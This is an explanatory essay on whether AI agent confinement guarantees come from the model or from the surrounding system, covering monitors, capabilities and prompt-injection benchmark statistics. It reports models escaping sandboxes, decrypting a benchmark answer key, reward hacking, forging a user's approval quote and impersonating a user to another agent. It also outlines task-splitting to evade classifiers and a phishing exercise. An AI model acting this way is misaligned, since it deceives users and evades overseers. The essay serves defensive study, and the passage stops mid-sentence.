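# Do Confinement Guarantees for AI Agents Belong to the Model or to the Surrounding System?

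## What does it mean to confine an AI agent, and what counts as a guarantee?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email. To confine an agent is to limit what it can affect and what information it can pass on, whatever it tries to do. Computer scientists have worked on confinement since the early 1970s, because the problem arises whenever somebody runs a program they do not trust on data they care about. Agents are a difficult case because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line, and its next action may depend on a sentence in a stranger's email.

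Developers can add protection at two levels. Model-level safeguards use a learned model to shape or judge behaviour. They include training, standing instructions (system prompts), and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. System-level enforcement sits outside the model and blocks an action regardless of why the model requested it. Whether training can support a guarantee, or only the surrounding software can, depends partly on what "guarantee" means, and people in this field use the word to mean different things.

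### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software combines the user's request and its own instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software executes it, adds the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of another tool call, which may be hundreds of calls later. The model never touches a file itself, because it only produces text that other software acts on.

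Suppose an assistant can read a user's mail and run code, and the user asks it to add up this week's invoices. The model requests a mail search, and the surrounding software adds the matching messages to the prompt. The model then writes a script to add up the invoices, and the software runs it in a shell and returns the total for the model to report. The assistant can interact with the outside world through the mail account, the files and network connections available to the shell, and any notes it stores for later sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls these interfaces the action boundary. The prompt and the model's reasoning lie inside it. If the model requests something forbidden and the software refuses, no security violation has occurred under the paper's definition.

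The messages enter the same prompt as the user's request, so the model may follow instructions contained in them, which is called prompt injection. The shell poses a separate risk, because a script can read files and open network connections without any further tool call. A checker that inspects only tool calls could check the request to run a script but could not control what the script did next. A sandbox (an execution environment that restricts access to files, system calls or the network) can also leave gaps. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides, so tools that a user adds from elsewhere have to supply their own protection.

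### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Even if the service can read only what it is authorized to read, it can still do harm by computing the wrong answer, which at least leaves evidence, or by passing the customer's data to the service's owner, which usually leaves none. Lampson called preventing that leak the confinement problem, and wanted a solution that would keep any program from leaking, even if the program stopped working under confinement.

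The note's examples of leaks range from obvious to devious. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It can hide a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It can open and close a shared file so that another program can read ones and zeros by checking whether the file is locked. It can also vary its load on the machine, sending a signal that a program running alongside can detect in the machine's performance. Lampson sorted these paths into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody meant for communication. The mail assistant has all three kinds. Its saved notes are storage, a reply to a supplier is a legitimate channel whose wording could carry more than it appears to, and the timing of its network requests is a covert channel.

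Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, would certainly work, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. A more usable rule lets a confined program call others that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The customer has to trust the supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs everything else. The customer must then control what goes into each remaining channel. For example, the customer computes the bill, and the supervisor slows the program down or adds spurious disk traffic so that the load on the machine reveals nothing. If that takes too many resources, an alternative is to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

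For Lampson, confinement is a constraint that the surroundings impose on a program while it runs, "not an intrinsic property of a program." By that definition, a model cannot confine itself, however well its developers train it. A well-trained model might still never try to leak, and the customer would then be just as well off with a service that was harmless but not confined. But any reason the customer had to believe the service was harmless would depend on the model.

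*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a limit on leaked bits cannot stand in for a limit on damage once sender and receiver can reason about each other. An ordinary program has no reason to prefer the most damaging part of a record, but a learned agent can pick out the one fact that matters, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis. A receiver with the same background knowledge then needs only a yes or a no. A capacity limit therefore supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender is not strategic, or the two parties have no shared way of settling on the harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in that fact. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment, and Lampson's bounds still hold as statements about information. It also assumes a receiver who knows what to look for, so it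 fits two cooperating agents better than a single assistant that leaks information by mistake.

### The reference monitor and what it depends on

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, dealt with access more than with leaks. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some legitimate user who could write and run programs would try to seize control of it. An agent with a shell is in much the same position as that user. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The panel judged that GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, did not meet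 this standard. Most of it ran with the hardware's memory checks suspended, and with its supporting software it came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to check.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that security engineers still cite. Complete mediation requires an authority check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Least privilege gives each program and user only the permissions the job needs. For the invoice task, that might mean read access to one week's messages, no permission to send, and a shell with no network. One way to grant such narrow permissions is through capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name a resource and carry the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that information could pass between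 users through any mechanism they share.

A monitor is only as reliable as the components it depends on. The trusted computing base, or TCB, is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For an agent, that usually means the host operating system, the sandbox, the monitor and the policy that the monitor applies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out of the TCB and treats it as a possible attacker, much as an operating system must cope with a hostile process. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, also excludes the model and the application code. In existing agents, however, the model often ends up as a central part of the TCB, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. They point out that if a probabilistic monitor denies unauthorized access 99 percent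 of the time, an attacker can exploit the other one percent.

### Three things people call a guarantee

A proof under stated assumptions has this general form:

*If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, then for every output of the model, property P holds.*

Because the result covers every output, it holds whether the model is well trained, deceived or hostile, and it still holds if the model is replaced. For the mail assistant, P might be that no email goes to an address outside the company. A₁ could be that the assistant can send mail only through the company's mail gateway, A₂ that the gateway compares addresses correctly, and A₃ that nothing the assistant runs can alter the address list. If the shell has open network access, A₁ is false, and the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the assistant.

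*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), for example, runs an unmodified agent inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and places a monitor at the machine's edge. Tool calls and scripts the agent wrote reach the monitor as the same kinds of file or network operations. The monitor can release an operation, refuse it, or hold it while the agent continues. When file changes are held, the agent continues on a private copy. Whatever the agent does, every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before release, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside.

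These properties depend on three assumptions: the monitored channels are the only ones, the host and monitor are correct, and the company that serves the model does not collude with the attacker. Hempel and colleagues exclude escape from the virtual machine, which is what most people mean by an agent escaping. They also exclude covert channels, which were Lampson's hardest case, as well as attacks on availability and harm from the text of the agent's answer alone.

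The three properties also don't ensure that the monitor releases the right effects. They hold however the monitor decides, so a monitor that released everything would satisfy them. KAIROS treats the choice of which effects to release as a separate matter, called authorization, and evaluates it with measurements. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that subjects tool-using agents to prompt injection, the system cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent.

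A proof can also cover the code that runs the agent and calls the model. To do this, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, wrote both that code and their security proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. Their central theorem is a form of noninterference. Roughly, data that the rules bar from influencing a protected result cannot change the probabilities of that result. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

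A measured failure rate is an estimate from trials rather than a guarantee. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports results from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1 percent of single attempts, and in 5 to 6 percent of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Which figure matters depends on how many times an attacker is willing to try, and either could be wrong for an attack unlike those in the benchmark. Christodorescu and colleagues make the general point that training a model never to do something gives a conditional and statistical assurance, whose strength varies with the inputs and the context.

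Engineers also trust a component because many people have tried to break it and failed. Anthropic applies the phrase "battle-tested" to hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), system-call filters and container runtimes. It reports that these standard parts held up in its own products, while a network proxy its engineers had built failed. That is a good reason to prefer standard parts, but it doesn't prove they are secure. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", which tested systems by trying to break into them. He argued that a successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed one leaves the system's security unknown. This is because, as Saltzer and Schroeder explained, preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it requires showing that one has anticipated every possible threat. Anderson's verdict seems too harsh for software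 that skilled attackers have had strong motives to break for years. But that record covers only past attackers, and a new model may be better at finding flaws.

### Who or what causes the forbidden action

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin. A user may misuse the agent, out of malice or carelessness. An outside attacker may reach it through a web page, a file or a tool. Or the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. The mail assistant could send the invoices to a stranger because the user pasted in a bad instruction, because one of the messages contained a hidden instruction, or because the model, unprompted, used an online service to check its arithmetic.

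Model-level safeguards handle these unevenly. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a routine-looking prompt that included a request to send out stored credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The company's model-level defences rely on the user's intent, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic has also seen Claude models choose on their own to escape a sandbox to finish a task, and to work out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. Its engineers find that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A low failure rate against prompt injection is weak evidence about how a model will behave in either kind of case.

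A proof that holds for every possible output covers all three causes, because it does not depend on what caused the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions and information flows regardless of their cause. The cause matters again, however, when a rule depends on where a piece of data came from. Hempel and colleagues authorize effects partly by tracking the source of each value, which assumes that the agent may fully follow injected instructions but does not disguise values to hide their origin. If the agent does disguise them, only the confinement properties still hold.

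### The positions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing limits outside it. The paper makes no assumption about whether models are hostile or how they will behave. Part of its argument is that attackers repeatedly evaded the defences researchers built into image-recognition models, and have since done the same to language models with little extra effort.

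The opposing view is that robust models and model-based defences can suffice. The position paper presents this view as an objection and names nobody who holds it, so the wording comes from its opponents. Model-level defences can cut successful attacks substantially, while outside controls take engineering effort, slow the agent and make it less useful. Hempel and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness. Under a strict version of their monitor, which refuses anything the policy does not clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7 percent of benign tasks, against 82.7 percent with no defence. They recovered the loss by letting a language model decide the cases the policy leaves open. This is a concession of sorts to the model-based view, although the language model has no authority beyond those cases.

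Anthropic holds that the environment and the model must each cover what the other cannot. It recommends containing the agent through its environment first and steering the model second, and it relies on the model where no outside control is available. This is closer to the position paper's view than the labels suggest, since the paper also welcomes robust models because they reduce the demands on other defences. Both disagree more sharply with people who think the model alone is enough, and with those who expect a sufficiently capable agent to break out of any container. Strong enforcement also depends on someone writing the right rules. Even a perfect monitor would hold the mail assistant to the wrong address list if that was the list it had been given, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls checking a policy against what users meant an open research problem.

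## What can be guaranteed about the model itself?

Most research on agent security is about making the model harder to misdirect. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests and to rank instructions by their source, and they add other models that screen text or review actions. These safeguards reduce how often an agent does something harmful on the inputs people have tested. No developer has proved that any of these safeguards brings that rate to zero or keeps it low on untested inputs.

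### How the safeguards work

A language model first learns to predict text. Alignment training then adjusts its weights so that it tends to behave as its developers want. Typically, people or other models score sample answers, and an optimization procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Agents also practise on simulated computers, where a program checks whether they finished the task. The model generalizes from this training, sometimes in ways the developers did not intend. While training Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice environments accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in environments outside the training set.

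Alignment training therefore supports a claim about how often the model behaves safely. Anthropic's system card (a published safety report) covers both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with more safeguards around it. On harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model gave a harmless response 94.67 percent of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions) and 99.53 percent of the time with the one from Anthropic's consumer site. The grading was strict, and many of the answers marked as failures discouraged the harmful act. In a separate test as a coding agent, the model refused 90.3 percent of the time across 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times.

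Rates from a test carry over to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this is in doubt for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. When Anthropic used interpretability tools to look inside the model during an automated audit, the readouts connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43 percent of the transcripts. The company gave little indication of whether that awareness made the behaviour better or worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

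Training can also teach a model which instructions to prioritize. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes ranking the developer's system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above web pages and tool results. The researchers generated examples in which lower-ranked instructions conflict with higher-ranked ones, and trained the model to ignore the lower-ranked ones. A mail assistant trained this way should read, but not obey, a line in an invoice that tells it to forward the whole mailbox.

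However, the ranks reach the model as markers in the same stream of text as everything else, and nothing in the model enforces them. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it with prepared statements, which set the command before the user's text arrives. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the instruction hierarchy as probabilistic at best, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade model-based attempts to separate instructions from data. A long record of broken defences supports the conjecture.

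Classifiers screen text entering or leaving the main model. Anthropic's prompt-injection probes, for example, inspect tool results and flag content that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Classifiers can also be the main difference between two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model sold under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

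A classifier can evaluate only the text it receives. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions the testers got further by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, each time with help from a less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well by themselves, so the practical harm may be small. Still, each request was acceptable on its own, and a classifier that blocked them all would also block ordinary defensive work.

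The remaining safeguard is a model that reviews actions before they run. Users tire of approving permission prompts, so Claude Code has an auto mode that pairs the injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83 percent of overeager behaviours before they execute, so about one in six gets through. The reviewer also has to infer what the user wanted from text, some of which the agent can write itself. In one case that Anthropic's monitoring caught, Fable 5.1 met a requirement for the user's explicit approval of a destructive operation by supplying a quotation that the user had never written. Incidents in which the model worked around a restriction made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored output.

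### What a small failure rate means

Simple arithmetic helps in reading Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, roughly 0.1 percent for one attempt and 5 to 6 percent after 100. If each attempt succeeded with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this comes to 9.5 percent, well above the measured figure. Rounding alone could explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.055 percent rounds to 0.1 and gives 5.4 percent after 100 attempts. Uneven risk across scenarios could also explain it. Suppose each attempt has a 1.25 percent chance of success in 8 scenarios out of 100 and no chance in the other 92. The average for a single attempt is still 0.1 percent, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker can expect to have succeeded in only 5.7 percent of them. Adaptation has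 the opposite effect, since an attacker who learns from failures raises *p* over successive attempts.

Rounding matters less in the figures for an older model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time at the first attempt, 33.6 percent within ten attempts and 63 percent within 100. If every attempt had independently had a 4.7 percent chance of success, the figures would have been about 38 percent within ten and 99 percent within 100. All 100 attempts failed in more than a third of cases, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

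Once many people use an agent, the number of failures matters more than the rate. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, about 1,000 of every million attacks that the agent reads would succeed, and a model a hundred times as robust would still allow ten. Most email contains no attack, but attacks are easy to copy. Anthropic's system card gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the email works on one assistant, it will probably work on many of the others, because they run the same model.

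Newer measurements are lower, though they come from a different test. Gray Swan, the company behind the Opus 4.7 benchmark, built this one with model developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which the company selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt, 0.7 percent within ten and 1.0 percent within 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, the rate within 15 attempts was 9.2 percent. Fable 5.1's results are based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.02 to 0.16 percent.

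Even a measured failure rate of zero does not rule out failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 95 percent confidence, *n* trials without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about 3/*n*. In Anthropic's browser tests, none of 1,100 attempts got past Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, which is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.27 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the trials.

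### Attackers who adapt

Real attackers can try attacks that the trials left out. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and prompt injection. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters, and most of their designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. Human participants in a prize competition broke all the defences they faced.

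Anthropic's system card compares two versions of an automated attacker, with everything else unchanged. Gray Swan runs the attacker, called Shade, against coding agents, with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

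| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Against the earlier attacker, Opus 5 failed less than 3 percent of the time. The probes helped every model, including Opus 5 a great deal, but even with them on, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in 35 or more of the 40 scenarios against each model. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive, with some reason, because Shade had trained on the same scenarios, while a real attacker usually cannot see the target deployment and risks detection with each attempt. The percentages therefore predict poorly what will happen to ordinary users, but they show that a low score against one attacker does not limit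 what a better attacker can do.

The Fable 5.1 figures also show that a safeguard against malicious users can weaken an agent's protection against malicious content. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier, which is meant to stop misuse, blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger Shade test, about 64 percent of requests went to Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was among these, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says that an attack must defeat auto mode's two layers, the probes and the action classifier, independently. Two layers that each miss 10 percent of attacks will together miss 1 percent only if their misses are unrelated, and an attacker will look for text that gets past both.

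Results also vary with the kind of work. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and this rose to 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with safeguards. Graphical interfaces are now less of a weak point for Anthropic's models, since Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in that setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones when the attack arrived through tools or outside content. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider in long office tasks,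 such as analysing a bond portfolio.

People disagree about whether such rates mean the problem is solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote that the company had "largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice", and attached a chart showing that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2 percent of the time within 15 attempts. In a blog post, Alderson replies that a security fix has to work every time, and that nobody would call a database vulnerability fixed if the fix worked 99.99 percent of the time. Alderson estimates that an attacker would need about 500 attempts. That many attempts would give the attacker a roughly even chance, since 2 percent within 15 attempts implies about one success in 740. On a later edition of the benchmark, with 670 more attacks and the classifiers switched on, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8 percent within 15 attempts. Cherny may be right about an ordinary user who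 seldom meets a skilled attacker, but Alderson's standard is better for an agent that holds something worth hundreds of attempts.

### When the request comes from the user

Injection benchmarks put the attack in content the agent reads. In Anthropic's internal phishing exercise, the attack came through the user instead, and Claude sent out an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

Repeating one prompt 25 times shows that the failure rate can exceed 0.1 percent, even for models from Anthropic, whose injection scores are among the best, though it doesn't give a general failure rate. The hierarchy of instructions didn't help, and the classifiers had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the person the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A more suspicious model might have refused, but it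 would also refuse some legitimate setup scripts, because many of them need credentials. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

### Why nobody has proved a model safe

A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, and researchers have proved such statements about some neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and had 300 internal units. A typical property was that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the network's score for "no conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. Language models are harder to verify because they are vastly larger and because nobody has a formula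 for "harmful". If the mail assistant sends the week's invoices to the company's accountant, it is doing its job, but sending the same file to a competitor is a breach. The text is identical in both cases. Whether sending it is harmful depends on who the recipient is and what the user wanted, and neither is a property of the model's output.

Certified robustness avoids the need to define harm. Instead of proving that an answer is right, researchers prove that it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, did this for image recognition. Their method adds random noise to an image many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. Let *σ* be the size of the noise, *p*ₐ a lower bound on how often the winning label comes up, *p*ᵦ an upper bound for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse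 of the normal distribution function. The answer then cannot change for any alteration of total size less than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ))

With *σ* = 0.5, *p*ₐ = 0.9 and *p*ᵦ = 0.1, *R* is about 0.64. On a standard image with about 150,000 colour values between 0 and 1, a change of this size, spread evenly, shifts each value by less than 0.2 percent of its range. The certificate guarantees that no attacker who stays within this limit can change the label, even one who knows the method. But it covers only very small changes, and the label may be wrong to begin with.

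Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to text in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Suppose an attacker appends up to 20 tokens (word fragments) of gibberish to a harmful request. Their checker runs a safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt with one token removed from the end, then two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of those versions is the original request, so if the filter would flag that request alone, adding the gibberish can't get it past the checker. If the 20 tokens could be anywhere in a 200-token prompt, the checker would have to try more than 10²⁷ combinations. The method also relies on the filter's definition of harm. It fits prompt injection badly, because an attacker who writes a whole email is not making a small change to a trusted original.

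There is also an argument that no general proof method could exist. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. Their container depends on a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), which determines whether running program *R* on data *D* would harm people. If this procedure existed, it could be used to decide whether any harmless program *T* stops on input *I*. One could write a new program that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm exactly when *T* stops, so applying Harm to it would settle whether *T* stops. Turing's result rules this out, so Harm cannot exist. A superintelligent machine could run any program, so on this argument no container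 could judge everything it might do.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to procedures that must give the right answer for every program. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, and they can build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". A single call to a language model always finishes, because the software does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each token and caps the number of tokens. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent can write and run its own programs, as the mail assistant can in its shell.

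More importantly, a monitor can refuse an action without predicting what the program will do. Let Safe be a condition that the monitor can check, such as "no email has gone to an address outside the list". Before each action, the monitor computes the state that would result and allows the action only if Safe would still be true. If Safe is true at the start, and nothing changes the state without passing through the monitor, then by induction Safe is true after every step. The proof makes no assumption about the program that chose the actions. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program will ever email an address outside the list, but the monitor only has to look up the address on each email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its argument on this kind of enforcement.

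Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor that watches a program and stops it can enforce only rules that are broken at a definite step. It can't ensure that the agent eventually finishes its task. It also can't fully enforce a rule that secrets must not influence what the agent sends, because that depends on what the agent would have sent if the secrets had been different. The monitor's rules must also be about actions rather than harm, so it will block some harmless emails and allow some harmful ones to approved addresses. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no procedure can perfectly separate harmful programs from harmless ones, and the monitor avoids this limit only because it solves an easier problem.

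### What only a model can judge

Many of the important decisions an agent makes within its permissions depend on meaning. If the mail assistant may write to suppliers, a list of approved addresses will allow both a polite reply about a late payment and one that reveals what a rival supplier charges. If the user asks it to clear out old drafts, file permissions can't show which drafts the user still wants. A developer could forbid the assistant to email suppliers or delete drafts, but then it couldn't do its job. Where no person is watching, a model has to read the text and judge what the user meant.

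One incident in Anthropic's monitoring records shows what such a reviewer can add. A user had told Fable 5.1 only to "post" a code review. When a second agent refused to act without direct orders from the user, Fable 5.1 started another agent and wrote to it under the user's name, claiming that the user had written the review personally. Auto mode blocked the command. An ordinary permission check would have had little basis for blocking it, since the user was allowed to post reviews and Fable 5.1 was allowed to start other agents. The problem was that the message was untrue, which only a reviewer that understood the conversation could have detected.

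Outside rules often depend on this kind of judgement too. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can write one set of permissions for it. An agent's job comes from a conversation, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the right permissions can change as the work goes on. Someone has to turn "deal with this week's invoices" into a list of allowed files and addresses, and users will rarely do it by hand. If a model does it, the quality of the list depends on how well the model understands the request. The paper calls for formal verification of policies produced this way, but a person or a model still has to state the constraints that verification checks the policy against.

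## How do capabilities and narrow tools limit what an agent can do?

Software has to record what an agent may do and check its requests against that record. Most operating systems use access-control lists, which specify which users may access each file or device and what they may do with it. The main alternative is the capability, which names a resource and grants the right to use it. A program whose only capability is for one calendar event can edit that event and nothing else.

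### Lists and capabilities

The idea dates from the 1960s, when many users began to share one computer. *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (Dennis and Van Horn, 1965; journal publication 1966) proposed giving each computation a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to an object and records what the computation may do with it. For a block of memory, that might be reading, writing, executing or some combination. A program refers to a block by the position of its entry in the list, so it can't address a block that isn't listed. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first capability machines, credits the paper with introducing the word "capability".

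*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access-control lists and capabilities behave differently in a running system, although they look equivalent when permissions are written as a table. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. An access-control list stores one column, and a C-list stores one row. When a program opens a file under access-control lists, it gives only the file's name, and the system checks whether the program's user has permission. The program never selects a particular right, so every request draws on everything its user may do. The paper calls this ambient authority. Under capabilities, the program has to present the right it wants to use.

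Because somebody has to keep an access-control list up to date, lists in practice name user accounts rather than individual programs, and all the programs a person starts share that person's permissions. Capabilities belong to individual running programs, so a user can start a program with only a small part of their authority. An agent launched from an ordinary terminal has no such limit, because its shell can open any file the user can open.

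The USENIX Security conference rejected the paper, according to Miller's *Notice of New Thread* (2003). Jerry Leichter, in a mailing-list exchange with Frantz (2015), called it a nice piece of work but also a polemic that answers objections by adding extensions to the capability model. Developers can get part of the benefit from ordinary lists by creating a separate account for each agent, but creating one for every task is much more awkward.

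### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

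The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. As Tymshare's engineers patched such cases, the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own installation, and no way to specify which it was using. His remedy was to give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and have each user supply a capability for the output file. A user who has no right to write to the billing file then cannot supply a capability for it.

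An agent with a user's full credentials is in the compiler's position. It acts with the user's authority, but any text it reads can supply the target. Suppose a stranger's email asks a mail assistant to attach last year's tax return to its reply. The stranger can't open that file, but the assistant can, because its request to the file system comes from the user's account. The stranger doesn't need to know the file's exact name, as Tymshare's user did with the billing file, because the agent can find it from a description in plain English.

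Capabilities protect Hardy's compiler better than they protect an agent. Miller and colleagues point out that a deputy with several rights must still use each one for its intended purpose. A compiler's code can do that on every run, but a model receives the user's request and the stranger's email in one stream of text and may use any of its rights for either. Capabilities still help because the stranger's text adds no rights and can redirect only those the agent already has. They help more when the agent holds fewer rights while reading the email.

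### Narrowing, passing on and taking back

Through attenuation, a program can derive a weaker right from a stronger one, such as permission to read a file from permission to read and write it. Delegation means passing a right to another program, and revocation means withdrawing it later.

In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, a program can pass a capability only to a program for which it already holds one. If no chain of capabilities connects a group of programs to the outside, no program in the group can pass authority out. The verified kernel seL4 also controls access through capabilities. A program can make access revocable by using a forwarder. Suppose Alice wants to let Bob use a resource temporarily. She gives him a forwarder instead of the capability itself, and the forwarder relays his requests until she switches it off. If Bob has shared the forwarder with Ted, Ted loses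 access too. A forwarder can also attenuate access, for example by relaying requests to move a calendar event but not requests to delete it. An agent's tool works much like a forwarder, because it controls which of the model's requests reach the calendar.

Agents mostly use services over a network, where a right usually takes the form of a signed token. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a token states which agent may perform which action on which resource, until when and how many times. A gateway checks these terms before each call, along with whether anyone has revoked the token. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further handovers allowed. If an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the new token, marked with a prime, must satisfy

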